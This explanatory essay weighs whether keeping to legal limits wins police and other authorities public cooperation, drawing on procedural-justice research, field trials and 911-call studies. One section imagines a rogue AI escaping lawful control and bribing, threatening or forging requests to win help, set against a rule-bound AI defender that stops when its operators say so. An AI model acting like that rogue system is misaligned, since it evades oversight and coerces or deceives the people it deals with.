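# Legitimacy, Informants and Public Cooperation as Advantages of Law-Bound Actors

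## How keeping to the rules could win help

Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies in many countries work under legal limits. They may not torture a suspect, search houses at will or punish a family for what one member did. The gangs, insurgents and smugglers they face ignore such limits. According to an old argument, the limits make up for some of the disadvantage they create, because people are readier to help an authority that keeps to rules. For example, a detective investigating a gang shooting needs a neighbour who saw the gunman to tell an officer and later testify in court. The detective can ask, reassure her, offer to move her family somewhere safer and, failing that, get a court order. To keep her silent, the gang can pay her, threaten her or set fire to her house.

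Angela Dawson gave the police the help they ask the public for, and they did not keep her alive. She lived in East Baltimore and was known for calling them about drug dealing. In October 2002 someone threw a petrol bomb into her family's house. The family escaped, and city officials say they then offered a move through the witness protection programme, but the Dawsons stayed. Two weeks later an arsonist poured gasoline inside the house at night and lit it. The fire killed Angela Dawson, her husband Carnell and five children, as NHPR's *Baltimore's Fight Against Drug Violence* (2003) recounts. A neighbour, Darrell Brooks, later pleaded guilty.

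The murders set off a local movement against violence, and NHPR describes closer cooperation among neighbours in the months that followed. Yet in 2004 Baltimore gang members appeared in a DVD titled *Stop Snitching* and threatened people who cooperate with the police. *Witness Intimidation*, Dedel's (2006) guide for police, cites the DVD as an example of intimidation aimed at a whole community. Gangs seldom need to resort to arson. Dedel writes that threats are much more common than violence and deter witnesses just as well. Some witnesses expect retaliation and keep quiet without being threatened. Silence is also easier to ask for, since the witness only has to do nothing. Other witnesses stay silent because they have close ties to the offender or distrust the police. A police force might reduce that distrust by its own conduct.

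### Kinds of help

Outsiders can help an authority in four main ways:

- Crime reports and tips. A tip is a single piece of information that someone offers to an authority, often anonymously.
- Informants and defectors. An informant has access to a group and reports on it repeatedly to a handler. A defector leaves the group altogether, sometimes through a defection programme, which is a standing offer of safety, leniency or reward to members who come out.
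- Institutional assistance, as when a bank, a hospital or a telephone company shares records or expertise.
- Allied support, as when another government passes on intelligence or hands over a suspect.

Some of this help is voluntary cooperation, which a person or institution could withhold without penalty. The rest is compelled cooperation, which the law can enforce. A telephone company's cooperation is compelled when it hands over call records under a warrant, and voluntary when it reports a fraud to the police without being asked.

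Lawful authorities have an advantage over gangs in that they can compel testimony with a subpoena (an official order to appear as a witness). This power has little to do with good conduct, because a police force that everyone despises can get subpoenas too. It also works badly on frightened witnesses. According to the police trade magazine Law Officer, many witnesses who are compelled to testify recant or lie while they still live in the neighbourhood where the crime happened. Courts also cannot compel people to share information if the police do not know they have it, and this includes most people who might call in a tip.

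An informant's help is hard to classify as voluntary or compelled. Suppose a man faces ten years in prison, and a detective tells him the charge could be reduced if he reports on his friends. He is free to refuse, in a sense, but whether refusing carries a penalty depends on whether prosecutors would have brought the same charge without the offer.

### Legitimacy and fair treatment

Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to act and deserves their support. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose surveys did much to bring the idea into research on policing, describes it in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006) as the property that leads people to believe an authority is "appropriate, proper, and just". It depends on what people think, whether or not they are right, so they can see a cruel government as legitimate or deny legitimacy to a decent one.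 Meares and Neyroud (2015) make the same point in *Rightful Policing*, explaining that psychologists who use the word study whether people defer to an authority and leave it to philosophers whether they should.

Legitimacy is separate from legality. Meares and Neyroud illustrate this with an arrest in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On July 16, 2009, Sergeant James Crowley answered an emergency call about a possible break-in and found Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard scholar of African American studies, in his own home. Crowley said Gates yelled at him, and Gates said Crowley ignored his requests for a name and badge number. Crowley arrested Gates. Crowley and many others maintained that he had acted lawfully, while Gates maintained that Crowley had treated him unfairly and had suspected him because of his race. Meares and Neyroud allow that both men could be right. They draw a compass on which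 lawfulness increases from west to east and legitimacy from south to north, so the best policing is in the northeast. They argue that too much street policing in large American cities is in the southeast, meaning that it is very likely lawful but deeply illegitimate in the eyes of the people whom officers stop.

Popularity is different from legitimacy. People can dislike a judge's ruling and still think the judge was entitled to make it, and a police chief can please a town by going easy on a well-liked offender. *Public perceptions of policing*, a review by Hanway and Hambly (2023) for the British Home Office, also distinguishes confidence from trust, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Confidence is general support for the police as an institution, and even people who never meet an officer can have it. Trust includes what people expect of the officers they may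 meet.

Fear can produce the same outward behaviour as legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber held that habit, fear and calculation each explain some obedience, but that rulers who want a reliable basis for their rule also need people to believe in their legitimacy. Eyal and Fu (2025) point out in *The Work of Legitimacy* that Weber then partly withdrew this claim, acknowledging that people may feign loyalty out of self-interest or submit because they see no acceptable alternative. The contrast between fear and legitimacy has nonetheless spread well beyond sociology. The U.S. Army's *Counterinsurgency* (2006), a manual on defeating armed movements that live among a population, makes legitimacy the main objective.

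The dominant view in research on policing is that an authority gains legitimacy through procedural justice, meaning fair treatment of the people it deals with. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, give its four elements as voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. In a traffic stop, this means the officer lets the driver explain, applies the same standard to every driver, speaks politely, and makes it clear that the purpose is road safety. Meares and Neyroud think these elements usually matter more to people than the outcome. They write that a driver who gets a ticket from a courteous officer feels better about the stop than one who gets rudeness and no ticket.

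None of the four elements is the same as obeying the law. An officer can be rude without breaking the law, or polite during an illegal search. Evidence that fair treatment wins cooperation therefore supports the case for legal limits only to the extent that fair treatment and lawful conduct occur together in practice.

### The cooperation argument

The belief that good conduct brings help is much older than the research. The Home Office's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) lists nine principles of British policing. According to three of them, police power depends on public approval, securing that approval also means securing the public's willing cooperation, and the more cooperation the police secure, the less force they need. The Home Office traces the nine principles to instructions for London's new constables in 1829, but Andrews notes in *The 'Peelian Principles'* that historians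 now generally agree that Charles Reith put them into their present form in 1952. Even so, Charles Rowan, one of the force's first two commissioners, did write in the 1829 instructions that a constable who keeps his temper and does his duty quietly "will probably induce well-disposed bystanders to assist him".

The modern version applies to any law-bound actor, not just constables. A law-bound actor is a police force, army, agency, company or AI system that accepts legal limits on its methods and has to answer for breaking them. The full cooperation argument has five steps.

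1. People notice whether an actor keeps to rules.
2. When they notice that it does, its legitimacy rises.
3. Higher legitimacy brings more voluntary cooperation.
4. That help is worth more than the rules cost.
5. A rival without such limits cannot get equal help by pay, fear or fraud.

Any of these could be false even if the others are true. People may not notice whether the police follow the rules. Few residents know what makes a search lawful, and Meares and Neyroud cite work by Meares and Tyler suggesting that the public does not recognise lawful police conduct when it sees it. If people respond mainly to manner, a force could win their help by being courteous while breaking the rules out of sight, at least until a scandal.

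Steps 2 and 3 depend on a belief that nobody can observe directly. Eyal and Fu object that Tyler's account is circular, since it says people find an authority legitimate because they find it fair, and finding it fair is already most of what "legitimate" means here. They also doubt that anyone can tell whether a person obeyed in a particular instance out of belief or for some other reason. Help is somewhat easier to study than obedience because researchers can count calls to the police or tips to a hotline. Survey answers about whether a person *would* call are weaker evidence, because someone who thinks well of the police is likely to give the approving answer to that question too.

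It also matters who believes an agency is legitimate. A tip line depends on ordinary residents, but a lawyer or compliance manager handles a request for bank records. Eyal and Fu, drawing on the sociologist Szelenyi, give much more weight to the beliefs of the staff who pass on and carry out commands than to those of the general population. That seems right for institutional assistance, since an agency could be unpopular with the public and still get quick answers from the few hundred people who handle its requests, or the reverse.

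People who defend legal limits often admit that the limits have costs. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the country's security service had no authority to shake suspects, hold them in certain painful positions, or deprive them of sleep beyond what an interrogation requires. The judges wrote that a democracy "must sometimes fight with one hand tied behind its back" but still has the upper hand. They also said it disturbed them that the ruling might hamper the fight against terrorism. Justice Kedmi wanted to suspend the judgment for a year so that interrogators could still use exceptional methods in "ticking bomb" cases if the Attorney-General approved.

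The court was optimistic because it believed that the rule of law and personal liberty strengthen a democracy's spirit, which is hard to test. The cooperation argument is easier to test because it concerns gains that one can at least try to count, and the results may contradict it. Kedmi's worry suggests that the rules do the most harm in rare emergencies, when hours matter, while the help builds up slowly over years of ordinary contact. Whether step 4 holds for a given force will therefore depend a good deal on how often it faces such emergencies.

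Step 5 is probably the easiest to forget, because it concerns the other side. Andrews cites the historian Emsley for studies that found similar levels of cooperation with the police in the United Kingdom and in states with a reputation as "dictatorial and oppressive". Perhaps people in those states cooperate out of fear, or perhaps people everywhere call the police for reasons that have little to do with rules, such as wanting a burglar caught. Either explanation weakens the claim that restraint gives an authority something its rivals cannot get. The two sides may also need different things, since a detective needs someone to speak, while a gang can often manage on silence, which is easy to get through fear.

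### Duty or expected benefit

Researchers offer two explanations of why people help the police. The normative explanation is that people think they should, because they believe the police have a right to enforce the law and a decent neighbour would support them. The instrumental explanation is that people expect safety and results, such as the police catching a burglar or arresting a gunman before he learns who informed on him. Steps 2 and 3 of the cooperation argument rely on the normative explanation.

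If the normative explanation is right, residents should keep giving information to a scrupulous, polite police force even if it solves few cases and cannot protect a witness. If the instrumental one is right, they should instead take their information to whichever force wins, including a brutal one. Most people presumably have both motives, and which one dominates may depend on how much time or danger helping involves. Reporting an abandoned car takes a few minutes, so a mild sense of duty could be enough. When a witness would have to name a killer who lives across the street, fear may outweigh even a strong sense of duty.

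Keeping to the rules could also win help from people who don't believe the authorities are legitimate. When a detective promises a witness that her name will stay secret, she has to decide whether to believe it, as does a fighter who is told he can surrender safely. An army can make the promise of safe surrender believable by keeping its own rules on prisoners, but if it shoots prisoners, adding a reward won't help, however large. People who respond to such promises act out of self-interest, but their cooperation still depends on the rules being kept. This seems to be the most robust part of the case for restraint, because it holds even if the public doesn't care about procedure or like the authorities.

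But the same rules can also scare help away. A fair trial usually lets the accused identify and question the witnesses against him, and a frightened neighbour wants to avoid that exposure. A gang that pays for information does not have to reveal its informants to the people they name, or let those people question them.

### Why the question arises for AI

The balance matters for artificial intelligence because there, too, only one side would keep to rules. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of any lawful operator. A sanctioned AI defender works with legal authority, under human direction, to find or stop harmful AI systems. The defender would accept limits that a rogue AI ignores, such as not breaking into a stranger's computer to look for hidden copies, not posing as an official, and stopping when its operators tell it to. Each of these limits puts the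 defender at a disadvantage against a rogue AI of similar ability. It therefore matters whether keeping to them would also win the defender help, such as a cloud company sharing its logs, a bank freezing an account or an engineer reporting a strange program, when the rogue AI could offer money, make threats or forge the request. If such help does not come, or if a good forgery would get it just as easily, the limits need another justification, such as the danger of an AI defender that nobody can restrain. The lawful side would then have to make up for its disadvantage with more computing power or more capable systems.

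## Fair treatment by police: surveys and field trials

Most research on the first three steps of the cooperation argument concerns ordinary policing, and much of it tests a model that Tom Tyler developed. In this model, fair treatment raises legitimacy, which does more than police success at catching burglars to make people obey the law and help officers. If the model is right, police chiefs can increase compliance and cooperation by improving how officers talk to people, though they have little control over other influences on crime, such as the economy and the age of the population.

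### The New York surveys

Tyler and a colleague tested the model by surveying residents of New York City. In the spring and summer of 2001, when relations between the police and the public were poor, they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of registered voters. Only 586 people, or 22%, returned it. In the summer of 2002, after the September 11 attacks, they interviewed 1,653 residents by telephone, with a response rate of 64%.

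The 2001 questionnaire measured legitimacy with nineteen items. Some concerned a duty to obey, such as whether people should accept a police decision they think is wrong. Others covered trust, pride in the force, and feelings such as respect and fear. Ten questions measured cooperation by how likely respondents said they were to do things like report a crime, help the police find a suspect or sit on a neighbourhood committee. The researchers also asked how well the police fought crime, how likely lawbreakers were to be caught, and how evenly the police served different groups.

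Legitimacy predicted stated cooperation better than police performance did. In 2001 the standardised coefficients were 0.30 for legitimacy and 0.11 for performance. This means that a person one standard deviation higher on legitimacy tended to score 0.30 standard deviations higher on cooperation than someone who gave the same answers on everything else. In 2002 legitimacy had a coefficient of 0.26 and performance had no detectable effect, although people who expected lawbreakers to be caught were somewhat readier to help (0.16). Legitimacy depended mainly on whether people thought the police acted fairly, with coefficients of 0.62 in 2001 and 0.35 in 2002. The 2002 pattern was much the same for white, Black and Hispanic New Yorkers.

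The pattern is real but modest. All the measures together, including age, income and education, explained 14% of the variation in stated cooperation in 2001 and 16% in 2002, so most of the difference in New Yorkers' readiness to call the police came from something else. In 2001, members of minority groups said they were more likely to cooperate than white respondents with similar views of the police. Black and Hispanic residents made up 73% of the city's victims of violent crime, so they may have needed the police more often. That would be an instrumental motive, to which the model gives little weight.

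The cooperation scale also combines low-risk and dangerous forms of help. Reporting a car accident, helping the police find a suspect and several kinds of volunteering all count equally towards the score. A respondent who was keen to volunteer but would never name a gunman could still score well. The coefficient of 0.30 is therefore weak evidence about the help that a detective on a gang murder needs most.

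In *Legitimacy and Cooperation*, Tyler and Fagan (2008) improved on the single survey with a panel study that questioned the same New Yorkers more than once. They again found that people who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to help them. Legitimacy made less difference to whether people worked with their neighbours against crime, which suggests that the legitimacy scale was not just measuring general helpfulness. Residents who felt that an officer had treated them fairly also came to see the police as more legitimate, whether or not they liked the outcome.

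*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) cites research suggesting that police effectiveness could matter more than fair procedure in some developing countries. Perhaps fair treatment matters to people mostly once they can count on the police to respond.

### Correlation and cause

Surveys like these show that certain beliefs tend to occur in the same people, but not whether better conduct by officers would make anyone more willing to help. Suppose a woman grew up with a much-loved uncle in the police. Because of him, she may remember a traffic stop as fair, regard the force as legitimate and say she would report a burglary. If the city then trained its officers to be more polite, her answers might not change.

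Trust in the police could also come first and shape whether people see their treatment as fair. A man who already trusts the police may think a curt officer is busy, while his distrustful neighbour thinks the same officer is hostile. In *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) re-examined the usual view that perceived fairness produces legitimacy. They considered which belief comes first and whether a stable trait or background produces both. A panel study helps more with the first question than the second, since the trait or background is present in every wave.

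The questions used to measure fairness and legitimacy also overlap. The 2001 fairness scale included a question on whether the police respect people's rights, and the legitimacy scale included one on whether they protect people's basic rights. It would be odd to answer yes to one and no to the other, so at least part of the strong link between fairness and legitimacy comes from this overlap. This is consistent with Eyal and Fu's charge of circularity.

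The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep pressed the causal objection in a 2017 exchange with Tyler in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*. They accepted that perceived fairness is closely associated with perceived legitimacy, and legitimacy with obeying the law. But they argued that nobody had established that a policy of treating people more fairly would change legitimacy or compliance. Tyler conceded that there was little such research on policing. He replied that large literatures in social psychology and management supported the model, and made it plausible that training could change officers and that fairer officers would gain legitimacy. Nagin and Telep welcomed his agreement about the state of the evidence. The remaining dispute was over what to tell policy makers, and Nagin and Telep wanted the weaknesses in the evidence stated plainly.

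In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) say they are not complaining about missing randomised trials. They think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood, culture and history, so one or two polite encounters should not be expected to change much. They still favour fair treatment, because they think it has value whether or not it reduces crime.

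Their objection concerned obedience to the law, but it also applies to cooperation. According to *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, three decades of research had produced little evidence that deliberate efforts to police fairly substantially improve public cooperation.

Some experiments support Tyler. *Procedural Justice Training for Police* (Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben, 2021) describes one in which Maguire and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a video of a traffic stop where the officer was fair, unfair or neutral. Those who saw the fair officer expressed more trust and more willingness to cooperate, and those who saw the unfair one expressed less. In two other experiments, people who read about unfair treatment by an officer or an emergency dispatcher said they would be less willing to cooperate. Posch, in a thesis of four papers on Tyler's theory, concludes that most of the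 causal evidence fits it, and that willingness to cooperate depends more on whether people think the police share their values than on whether they feel a duty to obey.

Because viewers are randomly assigned to see different officers, these experiments address the objection about the uncle, but not the one about a lifetime of influences. Viewers give their opinions right after the video, with nothing at stake, about an officer they will never meet. To find out whether the effect holds in real encounters, researchers had to change what real officers did.

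### Scripts at the roadside

The first randomised field trial took place in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Police there set up roadblocks and breath-test drivers at random, which normally takes less than 20 seconds per car. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 of these operations either to business as usual or to a longer script covering the four elements of fair treatment. Officers could use their own words, but a supervisor checked that they covered all four elements. The officers told drivers that the stop was random, to show neutrality, and explained their worry about drunk drivers hurting themselves or others, to show good motives. They also asked drivers for ideas on preventing crime and thanked them at the end.

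Every driver in the trial received a questionnaire to post back, and 2,762 of the 21,000 (13.2%) were returned. Drivers who had heard the longer script rated the police as fairer and were more satisfied with them. The effects were small as measured by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The script raised satisfaction by 0.18. It raised reported compliance with the officer's instructions by only 0.07, perhaps because nearly everyone stopped at a roadblock takes the breath test anyway.

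In one of the more quoted results, 17.4% of drivers in the script group said the stop had changed their views of the police, against 12.5% in the other group. As CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial* points out, the question allowed only a yes or no answer, so some of those drivers may have come away thinking worse of the police. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates justice programmes, still classes the trial as "promising".

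MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat it in Scotland but got a different result. Scottish police are not allowed to breath-test drivers at random, so the researchers used roadside stops from a five-week safety campaign over Christmas 2013. These stops were longer and more varied, with officers checking lights and tyres and sometimes issuing tickets. Officers objected to a fixed script, so the researchers gave them a card of key messages to work into the conversation, and a leaflet for drivers that explained the campaign and thanked them for their time. The researchers matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to use the materials. Questionnaires were given out before and after the materials were introduced.

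The leaflet and the messages did not help. Drivers' ratings of their stops improved over the campaign in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the leaflet, so satisfaction and perceived fairness fell relative to the comparison areas. These differences were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The leaflet and messages had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy.

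The Scottish result is weak evidence that the materials did harm, because drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%) and two comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. The result is better evidence that a card and a leaflet do not reliably gain trust. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put worried drivers at ease, and at least 80% of respondents gave favourable answers to every question about the encounter, so there was little room to improve. In Queensland, the ordinary stop was so abrupt that almost any conversation was a change.

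In later slides titled *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford add that they ran into problems with police culture and with how fairly officers felt their own organisation treated them. Scotland had merged its eight regional forces into one only months before the trial. It seems plausible that officers who resented the organisation would hand over its leaflet without much warmth, though that would be hard to detect from a driver questionnaire.

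Each trial tested a single brief encounter, so a supporter of the model could fairly argue that neither was a strong test of it. A better trial would change how officers behaved in the same place for months.

### The hot spots trial

David Weisburd and colleagues, who were not promoters of the model, ran a trial of that kind in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. Weisburd had chaired a National Academies committee that in 2018 found too little evidence to say whether fair policing changes attitudes or crime, and the team included Telep, Nagin's co-author.

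In each city, the researchers picked 40 hot spots, each a high-crime stretch of residential street between two intersections. They grouped the 120 streets by crime level and randomly assigned half of each group to procedural justice and half to standard patrol. They matched 28 patrol officers in pairs by race, gender and experience, and randomly assigned one officer from each pair to each condition. Both groups of officers worked their streets for nine months.

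The procedural justice officers had five days of training. After an introduction to hot spots and legitimacy, they spent a day on the four elements of fair treatment and on why history affects trust in the police. On the third day they practised in role play. The rest of the course covered diverse populations, people with mental health problems, how to apply the ideas on their assigned streets, and how supervisors would follow up. They had a one-hour refresher about three months later. The standard officers got half a day on hot spot tactics. The procedural justice officers were told to build trust and reduce crime, while the standard officers were told only to reduce crime.

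To see whether the training changed officers' behavior, observers rode along on 129 shifts, without knowing which group an officer belonged to, and recorded 508 interactions with the public. The researchers also surveyed residents at their doors before and after the nine months, except for the second Houston survey, which they did by telephone because of the pandemic. The table gives the trained group's results relative to the standard group's, in the same units as the Queensland trial.

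| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Fair conduct, as observers rated it | 0.39 | Yes |
| Disrespect, as observers rated it | −0.51 | Yes |
| Residents: police harass or mistreat people here | −0.47 | Yes |
| Residents: police use too much force here | −0.34 | Yes |
| Residents: police act fairly | 0.10 | No |
| Residents: police on this street are legitimate | −0.11 | No |
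| Residents: police in the city are legitimate | 0.11 | No |

The training clearly changed how officers behaved. They listened more, showed more neutrality and respect, and were rarely rude. They also made over 60% fewer arrests than the standard officers, so residents may have reported less harassment simply because they saw fewer neighbours arrested. The result on force is less secure than the one on harassment. Weisburd and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, and the force result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary two-tailed test.

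Crime also fell on the streets with trained officers relative to the others. In the six months before the trial, streets in both groups averaged about 18.4 recorded incidents. Over the nine months of the trial, the average was 26.1 on the streets with trained officers and 30.6 on the others. After adjusting for city and earlier crime levels, the researchers estimated a statistically significant relative decline of 14%. A comparison with the six months after the trial gave a 10% decline that could have been due to chance.

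Some of the drop might reflect changes in reporting. An incident enters the records only if an officer writes a report, and officers who arrest fewer people could write fewer reports. Weisburd and colleagues answer that the decline was larger than average in Cambridge, where even the standard officers made few arrests. Calls from the public, which do not depend on officers' reports, were about 9% lower on the procedural justice streets, but that difference was not statistically significant. A real but modest fall in crime seems the most likely explanation. The results do not support the fear that gentler policing and fewer arrests would let crime rise.

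The bottom three rows of the table, however, fit Tyler's model poorly. Police conduct improved and crime fell, but the belief that was supposed to connect them did not measurably change. Weisburd and colleagues state that their findings do not support the model.

The trial could have missed a gain in legitimacy for several reasons. Officers from outside the study still answered emergency calls on these streets and provided roughly half of all police time there, so a resident could easily have met an untrained officer the day after meeting a trained one. The trial was also too small to detect effects much below 0.2, and most residents may have had no dealings with the trained officers. In follow-up calls described in the National Policing Institute's *Enhancing Procedural Justice in Hot Spots Policing*, the trained officers did get higher fairness ratings from people they had dealt with than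 the other officers got, though few people answered in Cambridge and Houston.

People noticed fair treatment when they received it themselves, and residents noticed a decline in rough treatment on their street, but neither changed the neighbourhood's view of the police as an institution within nine months. This is close to what Nagin and Telep would expect, if such views take a lifetime to form. It also suggests that a force hoping to gain legitimacy this way would have to train most of its officers and then wait, perhaps for years.

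Another possibility is that good conduct brings help more directly than steps 2 and 3 describe, and that legitimacy is not the main reason for it. Residents who no longer expect an officer to harass them might be more willing to talk and mention which house is causing trouble, even if their opinion of the department hasn't changed. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure how much residents told the officers.

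### Stated help and actual help

None of the three trials counted tips. The researchers in Queensland and Scotland had only drivers' questionnaires. Vaughn and colleagues, who reviewed the Queensland trial and a similar one in Adana, Turkey, point out that both measured citizens' opinions, so neither can show whether fair treatment changes behavior.

The hot spots trial came closer, since researchers counted calls from the public. But they used the calls to measure crime, and the same number cannot easily measure cooperation too, because calls fall when there is less crime to report and rise when residents become more willing to report it. Weisburd and colleagues mention evidence that programmes with a lot of community contact can inflate reporting in this way. The 9% difference could therefore hide a rise in willingness, or willingness may not have changed. To separate the two effects, researchers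 would need a count of crimes that does not depend on calls to the police, such as one from a victim survey or gunshot sensors. They could then work out what share of crimes people reported.

The trials also leave largely untested the strict form of step 1, which is whether people notice that an actor keeps to rules. They varied how officers spoke and listened and, in the hot spots trial, how often they made arrests. None assigned some officers to obey the law and others to break it, which no ethics board would allow. The limited gains in these trials therefore came from courtesy and restraint beyond what the law requires. To learn how the public responds when police break the rules, researchers have to study cases where officers did so on their own.

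## Police violence and emergency calls, from Milwaukee to Minneapolis

In October 2004, Milwaukee police officer Andrew Spengler held a housewarming party attended by several colleagues. Two Black men, Frank Jude and Lovell Harris, arrived after 2:30 in the morning with two female college students, felt uncomfortable and went back to their truck. At least ten men surrounded it and accused them of stealing Spengler's badge. Someone cut Harris's face with a knife before he got away. Off-duty officers beat and kicked Jude, broke his fingers and pushed a pen into his ears. The women called 911 before partygoers took their phones. Two on-duty officers arrived. One stamped on Jude's face until he heard bones break, and the other watched.

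The public did not learn of the case for more than three months, until the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put it on the front page on February 6, 2005, next to a hospital photograph of Jude's swollen face. Protests followed, and about a month later the department fired nine officers. A jury acquitted Spengler and two others the following year. After more protests, federal prosecutors charged eight officers and won seven convictions.

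The newspaper story gave researchers a date on which a whole city learned of serious police misconduct. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, used it to test whether misconduct reduces the help police actually receive. They counted calls rather than rely on surveys, because what people think of the police may be a poor guide to whether they call. In one survey they cite, 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would report a burglary, although only 35% and 60%, respectively, expected the police to take them seriously.

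### The missing calls

They obtained every 911 call in Milwaukee from March 2004 to the end of 2010 and removed those about traffic, fires, medical emergencies and security alarms. For the Jude case they used weekly counts from March 2004 to December 2005 in each of the city's 596 block groups, which are census areas of about 1,000 people. Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the weeks before an event, extends it past the event, and compares the extension with what happened. In simplified form, their model was:

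log(expected calls) = a + b·t + c·D + d·w + e·w² + controls

Here *t* is the number of weeks since the data began, *D* is 0 before the story and 1 after it, and *w* is the number of weeks since the story. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden jump, *d* a change of direction after the story, and *e* a gradual return to normal. The controls included the month, the neighbourhood and the number of crimes the police recorded there that week.

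The estimate of *c* was not significantly different from zero, so calls did not drop suddenly. But *d* was negative and *e* slightly positive, so calls fell below the projected line and returned to it after about a year. Desmond and colleagues added up the gap to get a net loss of about 22,200 calls. People made about 110,000 calls in the same period, so about one in six expected calls was never made. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss. Calls about car accidents, which people make mostly because of injuries or insurance, rose over the same weeks. This counts against explanations such as a staff shortage at the call centre.

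The researchers looked at three other cases, with mixed results. Calls fell after the newspaper reported that a Milwaukee officer had broken the eye socket of a 19-year-old, Danyall Simpson, with a flashlight. They also fell after New York police killed Sean Bell in 2006, but rose after a transit officer in Oakland killed Oscar Grant in 2009.

Milwaukee had 87 homicides in the six months starting in March 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. Homicide counts depend little on whether people call the police, so the rise is probably real, but a rise over a single six-month period could have many causes.

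### A dispute over one week

Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on an outlier in the final week, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence.

The formula helps explain how one week could matter so much. Ten weeks after the story, *w²* is 100, but in week 47 it is 2,209, so the last observations strongly influence the fitted curve, and an unusual value there can change its shape for the whole year. Zoorob also tried methods that rely on the weeks close to the story and found no decline in calls in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. The raw number of calls was steady in those weeks.

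In *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) thanked Zoorob for finding the outlier and dropped it. They argued that the steady number of calls hid a decline, because calls should have risen with crime, which is lowest in February and increases as the weather warms. Recorded crime did rise between January and March, while calls stayed roughly flat. When they added weekly temperature to the model, calls again fell below the expected level, then returned to it after a few months. They called these results "highly consistent" with the original ones.

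That seems generous, because the estimate of 22,200 sums weekly gaps over most of a year, and a dip lasting a few months would probably mean a much smaller loss. The point about seasons is reasonable but hard to settle with these data. The model covers March 2004 to December 2005, so its only January and February are the months on either side of the story, and it has no ordinary February for comparison.

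A temporary fall in reporting is still plausible, since calls stayed flat while recorded crime rose. But the figure of 22,200 is too fragile to rely on, and the Milwaukee data alone do not establish that the police lost the public's help.

### Calls per gunshot

Much of this dispute arises because, as in the hot spots trial, the number of calls depends on both the amount of crime and people's willingness to report it. If a city has 1,000 crimes and people report half of them, the police get 500 calls. If crime rises to 1,250 and people report only 40%, the police still get 500. Similarly, according to *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, a US Census Bureau working paper, fear of deportation made Hispanic victims less likely to report crimes, but reported crime stayed level because crime against them rose. Controlling for recorded crime doesn't solve the problem, because the police learn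 about most crimes from the public.

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, used gunshot sensors to get around this. The sensors are microphones on buildings in many American cities, and they locate gunfire by comparing when the sound reaches each one. The system sometimes mistakes fireworks or a backfiring car for a gun, but its errors should not depend on what people think of the police. The researchers collected records of 12.1 million calls and 55,523 detected gunshots from 2020, in the parts of thirteen cities that the microphones cover. They divided calls by shots and propose the resulting call-to-shot ratio as a measure of attitudes toward the police.

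On May 25, 2020, Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer, murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, and a bystander's video spread around the world. According to the American Economic Association's *The George Floyd Effect* (2025), the ratio of emergency calls to gunshots in the thirteen cities fell from an average of 250 to 300 before the murder to about 125 afterwards, and stayed low until the end of the year.

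The ratio of calls to detected gunshots fell mostly because gunfire rose. Calls fell by about a quarter, while detected gunshots more than doubled. A doubling of gunshots alone would have cut the ratio to 50% of its earlier level. With calls also down by a quarter, it would have fallen to 37.5%.

Ang and colleagues argue that more gunfire should have produced more calls, so even a steady number of calls would suggest that people had become less willing to report. But most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire, so the ratio of calls to gunshots can fall even when people are as willing to call as before. Suppose a city gets 25,000 calls in a period with 100 gunshots, or 250 calls per gunshot, and each gunshot prompts one call. If gunfire doubles and each gunshot still prompts one call, the city gets 25,100 calls and 200 gunshots, and the ratio falls to 125.5. City Journal, the magazine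 of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a similar objection to an early draft that covered eight cities.

### Checks on the ratio

The researchers tried several other versions of the ratio. The table shows how far each fell after the murder, based on the March 2024 version of their article.

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| All 911 calls per detected gunshot | Over 50% |
| Calls per gunshot, leaving out traffic stops and patrols | Over 50% |
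| All 911 calls per person killed or injured by gunfire | About 75% |
| All 911 calls per gunshot or automatic alarm | About 31% |
| Calls about "shots fired" per detected gunshot | 22% |

The third row addresses the worry about fireworks, since fireworks do not cause gunshot wounds. But like the first row, its ratio falls when shootings increase, even if people report them as often as before. The last row is the most informative because it compares gunshots with calls about gunshots, and its fall is less than half as large. Ang and colleagues warn that call centres label such calls inconsistently, so even the 22% is a rough figure.

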